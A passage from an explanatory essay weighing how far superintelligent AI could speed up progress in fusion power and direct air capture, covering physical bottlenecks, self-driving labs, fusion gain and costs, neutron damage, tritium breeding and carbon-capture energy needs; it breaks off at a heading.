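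They also point to several disappointments. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak, although computing power was growing far faster. Research productivity, or progress per researcher, has been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time. All of this fits the model, but also other explanations. Researchers may be less productive because the easy discoveries are gone, not because physical inputs are scarce, and the chatbots the Danish workers used were far weaker than the systems of 2026.

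Matthew Barnett was much more optimistic in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends. He used the same kind of formula but divided work into tasks that people can do remotely, about 34 percent of the total, and tasks that they can't. He supposed that AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. The US economy then roughly doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, which he considers too pessimistic, and grows more than tenfold if it is 10.

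Barnett prefers the higher figure for two reasons. In early 2020, about a third of American workers switched to working from home, but output fell by only about 9 percent, and he thinks much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Most lie between 1 and 3, but the true value may be nearer 4 because researchers tend to publish the lower estimates.

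The pandemic is weak evidence for his case. The people who worked from home were mostly those whose jobs could be done there, such as accountants and programmers. Their experience doesn't show that more cognitive work can replace physical work such as welding. The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant while one input grows a thousandfold. An engineering company with unlimited intelligence might first replace many of its test rigs with simulations. The remaining work would then be tasks like pouring foundations, where more thinking saves much less.

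Restrepo (2025) removes the bottleneck by assuming that AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, and concludes that firms would eventually automate everything essential to growth, after which output would grow with computing power. A reader of Kording's post raised the related objection that robots may be limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, in which case better AI would soon make better robots. Kording and Marinescu's paper allows for capable robots by defining the slow input as whatever machines can't do profitably or aren't allowed to do. The formula still holds under that definition, but the remaining bottleneck might then be permits rather than construction.

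For a single power plant over a few years, the pessimistic case seems much more realistic, because more calculation cannot replace a missing magnet. Over several decades, people can build more factories and redesign products to need less material, so the economy as a whole may come closer to the optimistic case.

### Does intelligence itself have diminishing returns?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring AI capabilities, doubts that intelligence can keep increasing usefully. In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less once the ball is nearly a sphere. He accepts that machines will think faster and remember more than people, but says people can get most of these benefits from their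 tools.

Some problems have a bound that no amount of intelligence can beat. Suppose one of a cable's 1,000 sections is broken, and an engineer can only test whether a signal reaches a given point. Working along the cable from one end takes about 500 tests on average, but always testing the middle of the stretch that could still contain the break takes at most 10. A superintelligence with no clue about where the break was could not guarantee to find it in fewer than 10 either, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

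But the bound depends on the test. Engineers can also send a pulse down the cable and time its echo from the break, which locates the fault in a single measurement. Somebody had to invent that test, and Amodei expects inventions like it to loosen limits. Chollet may therefore be right about how well anyone can use a given set of evidence and still be wrong that smarter researchers would have little left to add.

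Chollet also accepts, in the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that systems that improve themselves can speed up, but he says that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's earlier conclusion that such systems tend to improve in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives a mathematical version. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, then after a time *T* its intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Going from 10 units of time to 100 then multiplies intelligence by about 20, which is too slow to count as an explosion. The post describes this kind of diminishing return as very plausible, by analogy with chess programs, but acknowledges that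 nobody can be sure that designing machines resembles chess.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes the other side, arguing from data on past progress that if AI systems took over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Even if this is correct, it concerns software, so it answers Chollet only on how clever AI could become, and a cleverer AI would still have to wait for physical construction.

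Smith's reply in Noahpinion is more useful for engineering. He argues that AI could matter enormously without being much smarter than the best people. Companies can run as many copies as they have computers for, and those copies may be able to use patterns too complex for any person to grasp, possibly in turbulence or the plasma of a fusion device. Smith presents the use of such patterns only as a possibility, so the number of copies is the more solid advantage.

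### Physical trial and error

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back economic growth. Physical products have to be built, and designers have always developed them by trying an idea, watching it fail and changing it. His argument depends on the claim that no superintelligence will ever simulate material objects well enough to make these trials unnecessary. He thinks people in Silicon Valley overlook the need for trials because they made their fortunes from software, which a company can copy to millions of customers without manufacturing anything. He also makes a political argument, which he illustrates with city water systems.

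Simulation can sometimes replace full-scale tests, but it works best close to what people have already measured. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992 and for decades afterwards relied on simulation to judge whether its existing weapons would still work. Those simulations drew on more than a thousand earlier explosions and on continuing laboratory experiments, and engineers had already tested the weapon designs. Simulation is less reliable for the new kinds of machine that inventors want to build.

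A superintelligence could still save a lot of time without eliminating trials. If each prototype has a 10 percent chance of working, a designer needs ten attempts on average. If better simulation and judgement raise the chance to 50 percent, she needs two. At six months per attempt, the average time falls from five years to one. This is probably the best reply to Fukuyama, because intelligence can play a large role even if products need physical trials.

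Developers can also run trials in parallel. Five prototypes, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working, give a 41 percent chance that at least one works. But they cost five times as much as one, and developers can't use one prototype's failure to improve the others. Neither method takes less time than a single trial. If a part has to run for five years to show how it wears, even a perfect design takes five years to confirm, unless somebody finds a faster test that engineers trust.

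Some trials are much smaller than a prototype. Noahpinion gives the example of refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades accumulating small tricks that nobody has fully written down. Smith suggests that a rival could put sensors around its plant and on its workers, let AI analyse everything they do, and quickly try many small changes. He imagines companies improving their processes five times faster than today, though that number is hypothetical. The method is plausible for factories that already run and can measure the result of a change within hours, but a company that hasn't built its first plant can't use it.

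### Automated laboratories

Researchers have already automated some of this trial and error in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the software starts from a model of what researchers know so far, picks the next experiment and translates it into instructions for the equipment. It then analyses the results, updates the model and begins the cycle again. Laboratories have used this method to improve catalysts, make new inorganic materials and develop drugs.

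Intelligence can help choose the next experiment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes this choice as software trying to maximize the expected usefulness of the result plus the information it would provide, minus penalties for cost and risk. The penalties matter because an experiment costs far more than generating text. Results are also noisy. To halve the random error in an average, a laboratory has to take four times as many measurements, however intelligent the software is.

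*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 measurements of how much these laboratories help. Its main measure, the acceleration factor, is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. The median was 6, so a search that would otherwise take 60 experiments typically takes 10. The factor tends to be higher when there are more variables to adjust, which is encouraging for complicated problems.

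This gain is real, but the advantage over people is probably smaller, because the most common reference method was choosing experiments at random, which no competent chemist would do. In many of the studies, researchers also ran no new experiments and instead checked how quickly the software would have found the best entry in a table of old results. One such test, on 2,121 possible catalysts, found a reduction of up to twentyfold. Tests with new physical experiments are rarer and more convincing. In one, with 85 sets of conditions to try, software found four times as many good films for solar cells as a method that spread its experiments evenly over the possibilities.

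The median factor of 6 also measures only the reduction in the number of experiments, so it leaves out the time robots save by running more experiments per day than people can. A laboratory that needed a sixth as many experiments and ran each one twice as fast would finish in a twelfth of the time. But if every experiment includes a month of waiting for a material to age, and each one depends on the last, ten experiments take at least ten months with or without robots.

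Most of these laboratories work with small samples, such as films, particles and liquids, so their results are more relevant to carbon capture materials than to power plants. Applying the factor of 6 to the imaginary project above would therefore be very generous. It would cut building and testing from 6 years to 1 and the whole project to about 5 years, a third of the original time. Licensing would take 4 of those 5 years.

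## How cheap could fusion power become, and how soon?

The imaginary project in the previous section took years even after design became almost instant, because people still had to build, test and license things. Whether fusion would also take years depends on how many of its unsolved problems engineers can solve by calculation.

Whether fusion fuel releases more energy than people put into it depends on its temperature, its density, and its confinement time, which is roughly how long the fuel would take to lose its heat without further heating. Physicists multiply the three and compare the result with a threshold that goes back to the British engineer John Lawson in the 1950s. For deuterium and tritium to keep themselves hot without outside heating, the product has to reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, where one keV corresponds to about 12 million degrees Celsius. A tokamak that held 10²⁰ nuclei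 per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, at 15 keV would need a confinement time of two seconds. Laser machines hold the fuel for less than a billionth of a second, so they have to squeeze it to a far higher density.

### Gain in the plasma and electricity from the plant

Fusion experiments are usually judged by their gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma (the hot, electrically charged fuel). Only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has achieved a Q above 1. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15, but they drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER's designers want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Zhao (2019), in *A forum on innovative fusion approaches*, pointed out that this Q of 10 also leaves out most of the power the site will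 draw from the grid.

A plant that sells electricity therefore needs a Q well above 1. The table shows an illustrative plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power. It turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity, and 40 percent of the electricity its heating systems use reaches the plasma.

| Q | Heating power (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Electricity used for heating (MW) | Left over (MW) |
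|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 480 | 500 | −20 |
| 10 | 100 | 440 | 250 | 190 |
| 25 | 40 | 416 | 100 | 316 |

Pumps, refrigerators and control systems would use some of the remaining electricity. A Q of 5 would be a major achievement in physics, but at that level this plant would have no electricity to sell.

### The leading projects in late 2026

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of MIT in 2018, is assembling a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC will not generate electricity. CFS designed it to exceed a Q of 10, and *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), by the company's own writer, argues that this leaves a wide margin for reaching 1. It describes two routes: running the main magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in an undemanding state, or using a weaker field and a plasma state that holds heat better.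 CFS has tested 13 of the main magnets and found them nearly identical. The company's chief science officer said in *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that SPARC is almost complete and will be switched on in 2027.

The tape in that order is for ARC, the power plant CFS wants to connect to the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s. According to ABC Money's *Hyundai Motor Commonwealth Fusion Investment* (2026), ARC would turn 1,100 megawatts of fusion power into about 400 megawatts of net electricity, and Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy more than half of it. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. Reviewers can find mistakes in the calculations, but they can't confirm how a plasma will behave in a machine nobody has run. CFS is ordering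 parts for ARC before SPARC has produced any results, which could save time but will waste money if the physics is wrong.

Helion, in which Sam Altman invested $375 million in 2021, has the most aggressive timeline, having promised Microsoft electricity by 2028 from a plant called Orion in Washington state. In February 2026 the company announced that its prototype, Polaris, had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. But temperature is only one of the three quantities, and Helion has not shown a gain above 1. By September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company was quietly hedging on its timeline. This seems not to have deterred investors much, since Stiffler (2026) reported new funding a week later in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*.

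Other dates are later or vaguer. Proxima Fusion, a German company developing a stellarator, hopes for net energy gain in the early 2030s, according to UA.News' *Proxima aims to launch pilot fusion plant first*. In 2019, ITER's managers planned to start using deuterium and tritium by the end of 2035, but they have since moved that date to 2039. The economist Claudia Kemfert complains in a report from DIW Berlin (2026) that people have said for 70 years that fusion will come in a few decades. That is a good reason to discount company schedules, but a weaker reason to expect failure, because earlier forecasters did not have magnets like SPARC's.

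### Which problems could thinking alone solve?

Plasma control is the best candidate. The equations are known, the experiments take seconds, and operators can try a new control program on an existing machine without building anything. Magnet design is similar because engineers can calculate fields, forces and temperatures quite accurately. But CFS still had to build large prototypes, which it tested in 2021 and 2024, before anyone could be confident the magnets worked.

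Neutron damage is much harder to work out by reasoning alone. A fast neutron knocks atoms out of position, and engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times this happens to each atom in the metal. Fusion neutrons also react with some atoms to produce helium, which gathers in bubbles and makes steel brittle. Neutrons in fission reactors have less energy and produce far less helium for the same number of displacements, so decades of fission data are only partly useful.

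Cheap power makes the problem worse, because an expensive machine has to produce a lot of energy for its size, which damages the wall faster. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026), by a group at MIT that includes the fusion engineer Dennis Whyte and the finance professor Andrew Lo, finds that a plant needs about 2 megawatts of fusion power per square metre of the surface around the plasma to break even. About four fifths of that energy leaves as neutrons, and a neutron load of one megawatt per square metre for a year causes roughly 10 displacements per atom in steel. A plant at the threshold would therefore cause about 16 displacements per atom a year, and a wall that can survive 50 would last around three years.

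No existing source of fusion-like neutrons is strong enough to test this properly. The main planned facility is IFMIF-DONES, near Granada in Spain, which will produce such neutrons by firing deuterium nuclei into flowing lithium. Its planners aim for 20 displacements per atom in less than two and a half years and, in a test space of a tenth of a litre, 50 in less than three years. If it starts in 2034, the first results at 50 displacements per atom would come in about 2037. A second round, with alloys chosen based on those results, would end in about 2040. A superintelligence could choose much better alloys for the first round and learn more from each tiny sample. It might also design a stronger neutron source, though that would still have to be built.

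A company can instead run its first plant with a wall that it expects to replace often. The MIT group found that the cost and speed of replacement matter a great deal. If a wall lasts three years and takes six months to replace, the plant can run 86 percent of the time. If the wall lasts one year, the plant can run 67 percent of the time. Better robots and a design that is easier to take apart could shorten the shutdown, so AI could help without finding a new material.

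Tritium supply is the other physical constraint. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so there is almost none in nature, and the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. A plant with ARC's fusion power would burn about 60 kilograms in a year of continuous running. It would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add lead or beryllium, which release two neutrons when a fast one hits them.

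The breeding margin affects how fast fusion could spread. If a plant breeds 5 percent more tritium than it burns, it gains 3 kilograms a year, perhaps enough to start another plant. If it breeds only 1 percent more, gaining the same amount takes five years. Both figures ignore decay and leaks. Physicists can calculate breeding fairly well, but they need experiments to learn how much tritium soaks into the walls and how quickly operators can extract it. The UK Atomic Energy Authority is setting up a £200 million programme called LIBRTI to measure breeding, and ITER's managers plan to test sections of breeding blanket. No fusion machine has yet run with a complete blanket.

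### What AI has done for fusion so far

The best-known results concern plasma control. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train a controller for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. They trained it in a simulator and then used it to run the real machine, where it adjusted the voltages on 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several difficult shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

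Two years later Jaemin Seo and colleagues tackled tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin, letting heat escape. They trained a neural network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to estimate the risk of tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second program adjusted the heating beams and the shape of the plasma to keep that risk low. The system worked in experiments on DIII-D, which does not produce significant fusion power.

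Results from 2025 are more relevant to machines that have not yet run. Allen Wang and colleagues, mostly at MIT, combined physics equations with a neural network to plan how to shut a plasma down safely. They had data from 311 TCV pulses, only five of them in the high-performance state that a power plant would need. Their plans improved the shutdowns, and in one test the model made useful predictions with 20 percent more current than usual. This is encouraging because a new tokamak starts with no data, but SPARC will differ from existing machines by much more than 20 percent.

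Also in 2025, Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore described a model, trained on simulations and earlier shots, that had estimated a more than 70 percent chance of ignition for the laser experiment of December 2022. One success can't show that the forecast was well calibrated. For SPARC, researchers at CFS and two national laboratories trained a network called HEAT-ML on about 1,000 simulations to find where parts of the exhaust region shield others from the worst heat. A calculation that took about 30 minutes now takes milliseconds, so an engineer can try thousands of shapes for the tiles that protect the vessel.

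These are real advances, and a superintelligence would presumably go far beyond them, but none concerns neutron damage or tritium supply.

### What the electricity would cost

The cost of capital per megawatt-hour depends on the plant's price, the interest rate *r*, the plant's life *n* in years, and how much of the time it runs. Multiplying the price by *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) converts it into equal annual payments over the plant's life. This factor is about 0.081 at 7 percent over 30 years, so a hypothetical plant that costs $6,000 per kilowatt has to earn about $484 per kilowatt each year to cover its capital cost. If it runs 85 percent of the time, each kilowatt of capacity produces 7.4 megawatt-hours a year, so capital alone costs about $65 per megawatt-hour.

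Suppose the reactor accounts for half of that capital cost and a superintelligence makes it free. The turbines, buildings and grid connection would still cost about $32. If construction took six years, interest during that time would add roughly a fifth to the capital cost, with or without the reactor. Staff and maintenance would be extra.

Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) pooled published estimates for all these items from 56 studies in *Too cheap to meter?*. Their inputs for the tenth magnetic-confinement plant imply operation and maintenance costs of a little under $30 per megawatt-hour. Even if the reactor were free, financing were at 4 percent and maintenance cost half what they assume, the electricity would cost about $37 per megawatt-hour, which would be a good price in most countries but far from free.

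Their main result is much higher. They turned the estimates into probability distributions and sampled from them 10,000 times, using a discount rate of 7 percent. The median cost was $207 per megawatt-hour for the first magnetic plant and $115 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars. At today's prices, these figures would be about 30 percent higher. The mean for the tenth laser plant was $110. Discount rates of 3 and 5 percent reduced the figures by 19 to 38 percent.

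Pooling these estimates doesn't make them reliable, because nobody has built one of the plants. Most of the studies date from 1985 to 2015, before magnets like SPARC's, so they may overestimate how large a plant must be, but they may be too optimistic about everything else. Böhnlein and colleagues left out the costs of decommissioning and replacing components, and *Optimizing the cost of the STEP programme*, about Britain's planned prototype plant, warns that estimates made before engineers have prototyped the special components can be wildly uncertain.

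Some projections are far lower. *A simplified economic model for inertial fusion* (Hawker, 2020) found laser-type designs that could produce electricity for $25. Hawker worked for a fusion company and called the inputs optimistic. The more competitive designs needed a gain above 500 and more than 5 gigajoules per shot. The National Ignition Facility's April 2025 shot had a gain of about 4 and released 8.6 megajoules, nearly 600 times less than 5 gigajoules.

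### How fast would the cost fall?

The projections for later plants depend on the experience rate. Böhnlein and colleagues compared the published costs of first and tenth plants and found an implied average rate of 19.5 percent for magnetic fusion and 30 percent for laser fusion.

A team at ETH Zurich thinks rates like these are implausible. They asked fusion experts to judge the size and complexity of fusion plants and how much each plant would need customizing, then looked at how quickly costs had fallen for other technologies with similar traits. This gave a rate of 2 to 8 percent, compared with the 8 to 20 percent assumed in previous studies. In a policy brief in *Nuclear energy*, Tang, Noll and colleagues advised governments not to rely on fusion unless developers find designs with different characteristics.

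The difference is very large over many plants. This table starts from $12,592 per kilowatt, the mean published cost of a first magnetic fusion plant in Böhnlein and colleagues' data. I calculated the other figures to illustrate the difference, not to forecast costs.

| Experience rate | Tenth plant ($/kW) | Hundredth plant ($/kW) | Plants needed to reach $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,000 | 2,900 | 10 |
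| 8% | 9,500 | 7,200 | about 470 |
| 5% | 10,600 | 9,000 | about 22,000 |
| 2% | 11,800 | 11,000 | about 100 billion |

At 2 percent, experience would never make fusion cheap. The first plants would have to be cheap already.

Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of CFS, objected that the Zurich team had not contacted anyone building a machine. Flanakin reports in *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?* that Mumgaard said CFS has shown it can cut the cost of every component, and that what matters is how quickly companies can manufacture and install plants. He has an obvious interest, and cheaper components don't guarantee a cheaper plant. But he is right that the Zurich range comes from other technologies, not fusion.

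The Zurich range might also matter less if a superintelligence could learn from simulation much of what manufacturers learn by building, because the first plant it built could resemble what would otherwise have been the hundredth.

### The price fusion has to beat

Fusion's main competitor is probably solar power with batteries. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* estimates that 5 kilowatts of panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries can supply one kilowatt 97 percent of the time for $39 to $52 per megawatt-hour. But this estimate spreads the cost over 25 years with no explicit interest. At 7 percent interest, the same equipment costs about $86 to $115 per megawatt-hour. In 2025, the energy think tank Ember estimated $104 for a similar system in Las Vegas.

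On equal terms, the illustrative fusion plant, at $65 for capital plus construction interest and maintenance, costs roughly the same as solar power with batteries in a desert. Fusion would compare better in places with dark winters, where a few hours of storage is not enough, and worse where wind, hydropower or existing nuclear stations can cheaply fill the gaps in solar output. It would also have to compete with solar prices in the year it arrives. *Is fusion too late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) treats the rapid growth of renewables as a central uncertainty for investors.

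### Could a new design avoid steam or shrink the plant?

Splitting Infinity's main objection is that a fusion plant that boils water is a steam plant with a more expensive source of heat. Fission reactors already supply heat with simpler equipment, and they have struggled to compete. Even if the reactor were free, $32 of the cost would remain, which supports this objection. AI might make turbines and buildings cheaper too, but that would help fission and geothermal plants just as much.

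The obvious alternative is to generate electricity without steam. In Helion's machine, the plasma expands after each pulse and pushes against the magnetic field, which drives a current back into the capacitors that started the pulse. This can't recover much energy from deuterium-tritium fusion, because most of that energy is carried by neutrons, which have no charge and pass straight through the field. Helion therefore plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which releases most of its energy in charged particles but requires a higher temperature. Helium-3 is also so rare that Helion would have to make it.

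The idea of using fuels that don't produce neutrons is old. Lidsky (1983), a fusion scientist at MIT, thought that the problems of fusing deuterium and tritium were probably insurmountable and that neutron-free fuels would avoid them, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build a reactor that could ignite such fuels.

Helion's energy margin also looks thin. Its chief executive says that power electronics lose 5 to 10 percent of the electricity that passes through them, and that halving these losses could double a fusion system's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*. If that is right, the net output equals half the losses, or 2.5 to 5 percent of the circulating energy. A small shortfall elsewhere in the machine could then eliminate it. But better engineering can bring quick gains on this kind of problem, and people can test a switch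 in an afternoon.

Splitting Infinity gives an optimistic estimate of $36 per megawatt-hour for fusion with direct conversion. Almost all of that is a guess, because the author takes the cost of the deuterium, about 36 cents per megawatt-hour, and multiplies it by 100 to cover everything else.

Stronger magnets could shrink the plant. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field is 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, which allows about 28 times as much power from the same volume. But the layer that absorbs neutrons and breeds tritium has to be about a metre thick however small the plasma is, and *The Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production* says there is probably a minimum economic size. A smaller machine with the same output saves on magnets and concrete, but more neutrons pass through each square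 metre of its wall, so the wall has to be replaced sooner.

A superintelligence would be well suited to searching for a design that avoids this trade-off. It could find one, since people have explored only a few kinds of machine in depth, but such a design may not exist.

### When could cheap fusion arrive?

Fusion plants could produce electricity well before they produce it cheaply. Suppose CFS meets its schedule and ARC starts in 2033. Its operators would need about three years to learn how the wall holds up, and building a redesigned plant might take another five, so it would open in 2041. If a superintelligence got the wall right without waiting for those operating results and cut construction to three years, the redesigned plant would open in 2036. These are guesses about a single plant, and they leave out licensing.

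Solar power would also improve in the meantime. If the cost of Ember's system fell by 5 percent a year, it would reach about $48 per megawatt-hour by 2040. A superintelligence that could improve a tokamak could presumably improve batteries too.

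## How cheap could removing carbon dioxide from the air become?

Cheap electricity from fusion or solar panels would lower the cost of direct air capture, which uses a great deal of energy. The theoretical minimum is only a small part of the energy used, so better designs could use much less. But an operator also has to pay for fans, filters, kilns, pipelines and wells, and needs customers willing to pay for the carbon removal.

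### The minimum energy

Carbon dioxide mixes with air by itself, and separating the two takes work. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) from a large volume of air, the minimum is

W = RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and x is the fraction of the air's molecules that are carbon dioxide. To see why, imagine a membrane that only carbon dioxide can cross. The gas arrives on the far side at the pressure it had in the air, which is x atmospheres. Somebody then has to compress it to one atmosphere, and RT ln(1/x) is the work needed to compress a mole of gas by a factor of 1/x slowly and without warming it.

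At 25 degrees Celsius, RT is 2.48 kilojoules per mole. Air contains about 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so 1/x is about 2,380 and its natural logarithm is 7.78. The minimum energy is therefore about 19 kilojoules per mole. A tonne of carbon dioxide contains roughly 22,700 moles, so the minimum per tonne is 0.44 gigajoules, or about 120 kilowatt-hours. At $40 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $5. A plant that captures three quarters of the carbon dioxide in the air passing through it needs about 7 percent more energy, because the remaining carbon dioxide becomes more dilute as the plant removes it.

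Dilution adds more to the cost of equipment than to the theoretical minimum energy, which depends on the logarithm of the concentration. Carbon dioxide is nearly 300 times as concentrated in coal exhaust as in air, but the formula still gives a minimum of 33 kilowatt-hours per tonne for exhaust, more than a quarter of the figure for air. *Direct air capture of CO2* estimates that a plant working on air needs nearly 300 times as much contactor area, the surface where the gas meets the chemical that binds it, as one working on coal exhaust.

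According to *Solar Air-to-Fuel Technologies for a Circular Carbon Economy*, real systems use 5 to 9 gigajoules per tonne, or 11 to 20 times the minimum. The comparison is a little unfair because most of that energy is heat, which is usually cheaper than electricity. But the gap is still large, mostly because real systems have to work quickly, while the minimum applies to an infinitely slow process. To capture carbon dioxide quickly from such a dilute gas, engineers use chemicals that bind it strongly, and releasing it then takes a lot of energy.

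### Liquid solvents

The Canadian company Carbon Engineering developed the best-documented liquid process. Keith, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *A Process for Capturing CO2 from the Atmosphere*, described it as two linked chemical loops with four main steps:

1. Fans draw air through plastic packing wet with potassium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form potassium carbonate.
2. Calcium hydroxide turns the carbonate into pellets of calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone, and restores the potassium hydroxide.
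3. A kiln heats the pellets to 900 degrees, which drives off nearly pure carbon dioxide and leaves lime.
4. Water turns the lime back into calcium hydroxide for the second step.

The reaction in the kiln takes 178 kilojoules per mole, about nine times the minimum for the whole separation. The first step releases 96 kilojoules per mole, but at around 20 degrees, which is too cool to be useful. In one version of the design, the plant needs 5.25 gigajoules of natural gas and 366 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of carbon dioxide captured, about 1,800 kilowatt-hours in all. Compressing the captured carbon dioxide for a pipeline takes 132 kilowatt-hours of that total, slightly more than the theoretical minimum for separating it from the air. The plant takes in some 2,200 tonnes of air for each tonne it captures, so the designers had to keep resistance to the airflow very low, and the air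 loses less than a thousandth of its pressure on the way through.

Because burning gas in the plant also produces carbon dioxide, the operator of the all-gas version has to store 1.46 million tonnes a year while capturing only 0.98 million from the air. *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews* (van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 800 papers, notes that in hot, dry places the plant can also lose more than 10 tonnes of water to evaporation per tonne of carbon dioxide captured.

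The oil company Occidental bought Carbon Engineering in 2023 and has built a plant in Texas called Stratos, with a planned capacity of 500,000 tonnes a year. Occidental's subsidiary 1PointFive (2026) said in January that Stratos was starting up and that it had sold the consultancy Bain 9,000 tonnes of removal over three years, which is 0.6 percent of the plant's planned capacity for that period.

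### Solid sorbents

Most existing plants use a solid filter instead. Its surface carries amines, nitrogen compounds related to ammonia that bind carbon dioxide but hardly any nitrogen or oxygen. Fans blow air through the filter until it is nearly full of carbon dioxide. The operator then closes the chamber, pumps out most of the air and heats the filter to between 80 and 120 degrees Celsius. The carbon dioxide comes off, a pump collects it, and the filter cools before the next round.

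Van der Spek and colleagues found a median estimate of 9 gigajoules of heat and 0.8 gigajoules of electricity per tonne of carbon dioxide captured. Releasing the carbon dioxide from the filter takes only 1.6 to 2.7 gigajoules. Most of the remaining heat warms the filter and drives off water that it has picked up from the air, so a filter that did not pick up water would save a lot of energy. The required temperature is also low enough for a heat pump to supply the heat. If a heat pump delivered 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, supplying the 9 gigajoules (2,500 kilowatt-hours) of heat would take 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

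These are mostly estimates from models, and companies have published little about how their plants perform. The Swiss company Climeworks is an exception. Its Orca plant in Iceland was designed to capture 3,000 tonnes a year, but it removed 487 tonnes in 2022, while engineers were fixing mechanical problems, and 1,000 tonnes in 2023. A plant running at a third of capacity has nearly the same fixed costs as one running at full capacity, so its capital cost per tonne is about three times as high.

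In 2024 Climeworks opened a successor, Mammoth, with a capacity of up to 36,000 tonnes a year (ASME, *Carbon Capture Costs Needs Reassessment, Engineers Say*). The Icelandic newspaper Heimildin reported in 2025 that Mammoth had captured only 105 tonnes in its first ten months, before most of its collectors were in place. Progress has also been slow in North America, where Canada's Deep Sky became the first company to deliver verified direct air capture credits in June 2026 (Stephenson 2026, *Canadian company delivers North America’s first direct air capture carbon credits*).

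### Electrochemical capture

Newer processes use electricity instead of heating a filter or a kiln. In one type, a current changes a dissolved molecule so that it takes up hydrogen ions. This makes the liquid alkaline, so it absorbs carbon dioxide. Reversing the reaction releases the ions, which makes the liquid more acidic, and the carbon dioxide bubbles out.

If each electron moves one molecule of carbon dioxide, an electrochemical cell uses about 610 kilowatt-hours per tonne for every volt applied, and the theoretical minimum energy corresponds to 0.2 volts. But a cell running close to that minimum would work extremely slowly, so the operator would need a vast number of cells. *Continuous Electrochemical Carbon Capture via Redox-Mediated pH Swing* reports that faster capture used more energy, mainly because it needed a higher voltage. The tests used gas with 10 and 20 percent carbon dioxide,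 similar to factory exhaust, and capturing carbon dioxide from such gas is much easier than capturing it from air.

Every process involves this trade-off between energy and equipment. If electricity became very cheap, designers would build fewer machines and run them harder. Spending on equipment would then fall too, so the total savings would be larger than electricity's share of today's costs suggests.

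### Capture from exhaust

Point-source capture is cheaper than direct air capture because the gas is more concentrated. The Roots of Progress' *We should install a thermostat on the Earth*, an optimistic essay about controlling the climate with technology, estimates the cost of point-source capture at around $50 to $100 per tonne, with perhaps $10 more for transport and storage. At a total of $80 per tonne, this would add about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to the price of American electricity. The same essay gives $250 to $600 per tonne for direct air capture.

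The cheapest sources of carbon dioxide are plants that already have to remove it from natural gas before selling the gas. Adams, in *BKV starts up Eagle Ford, Cotton Cove CCS plants in Texas*, described two such projects that together should store more than 120,000 tonnes a year, over three times Mammoth's capacity. It makes sense to capture concentrated carbon dioxide like this before removing it from the air, but point-source capture does little about emissions from aircraft or farms.

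### What would a tonne cost?

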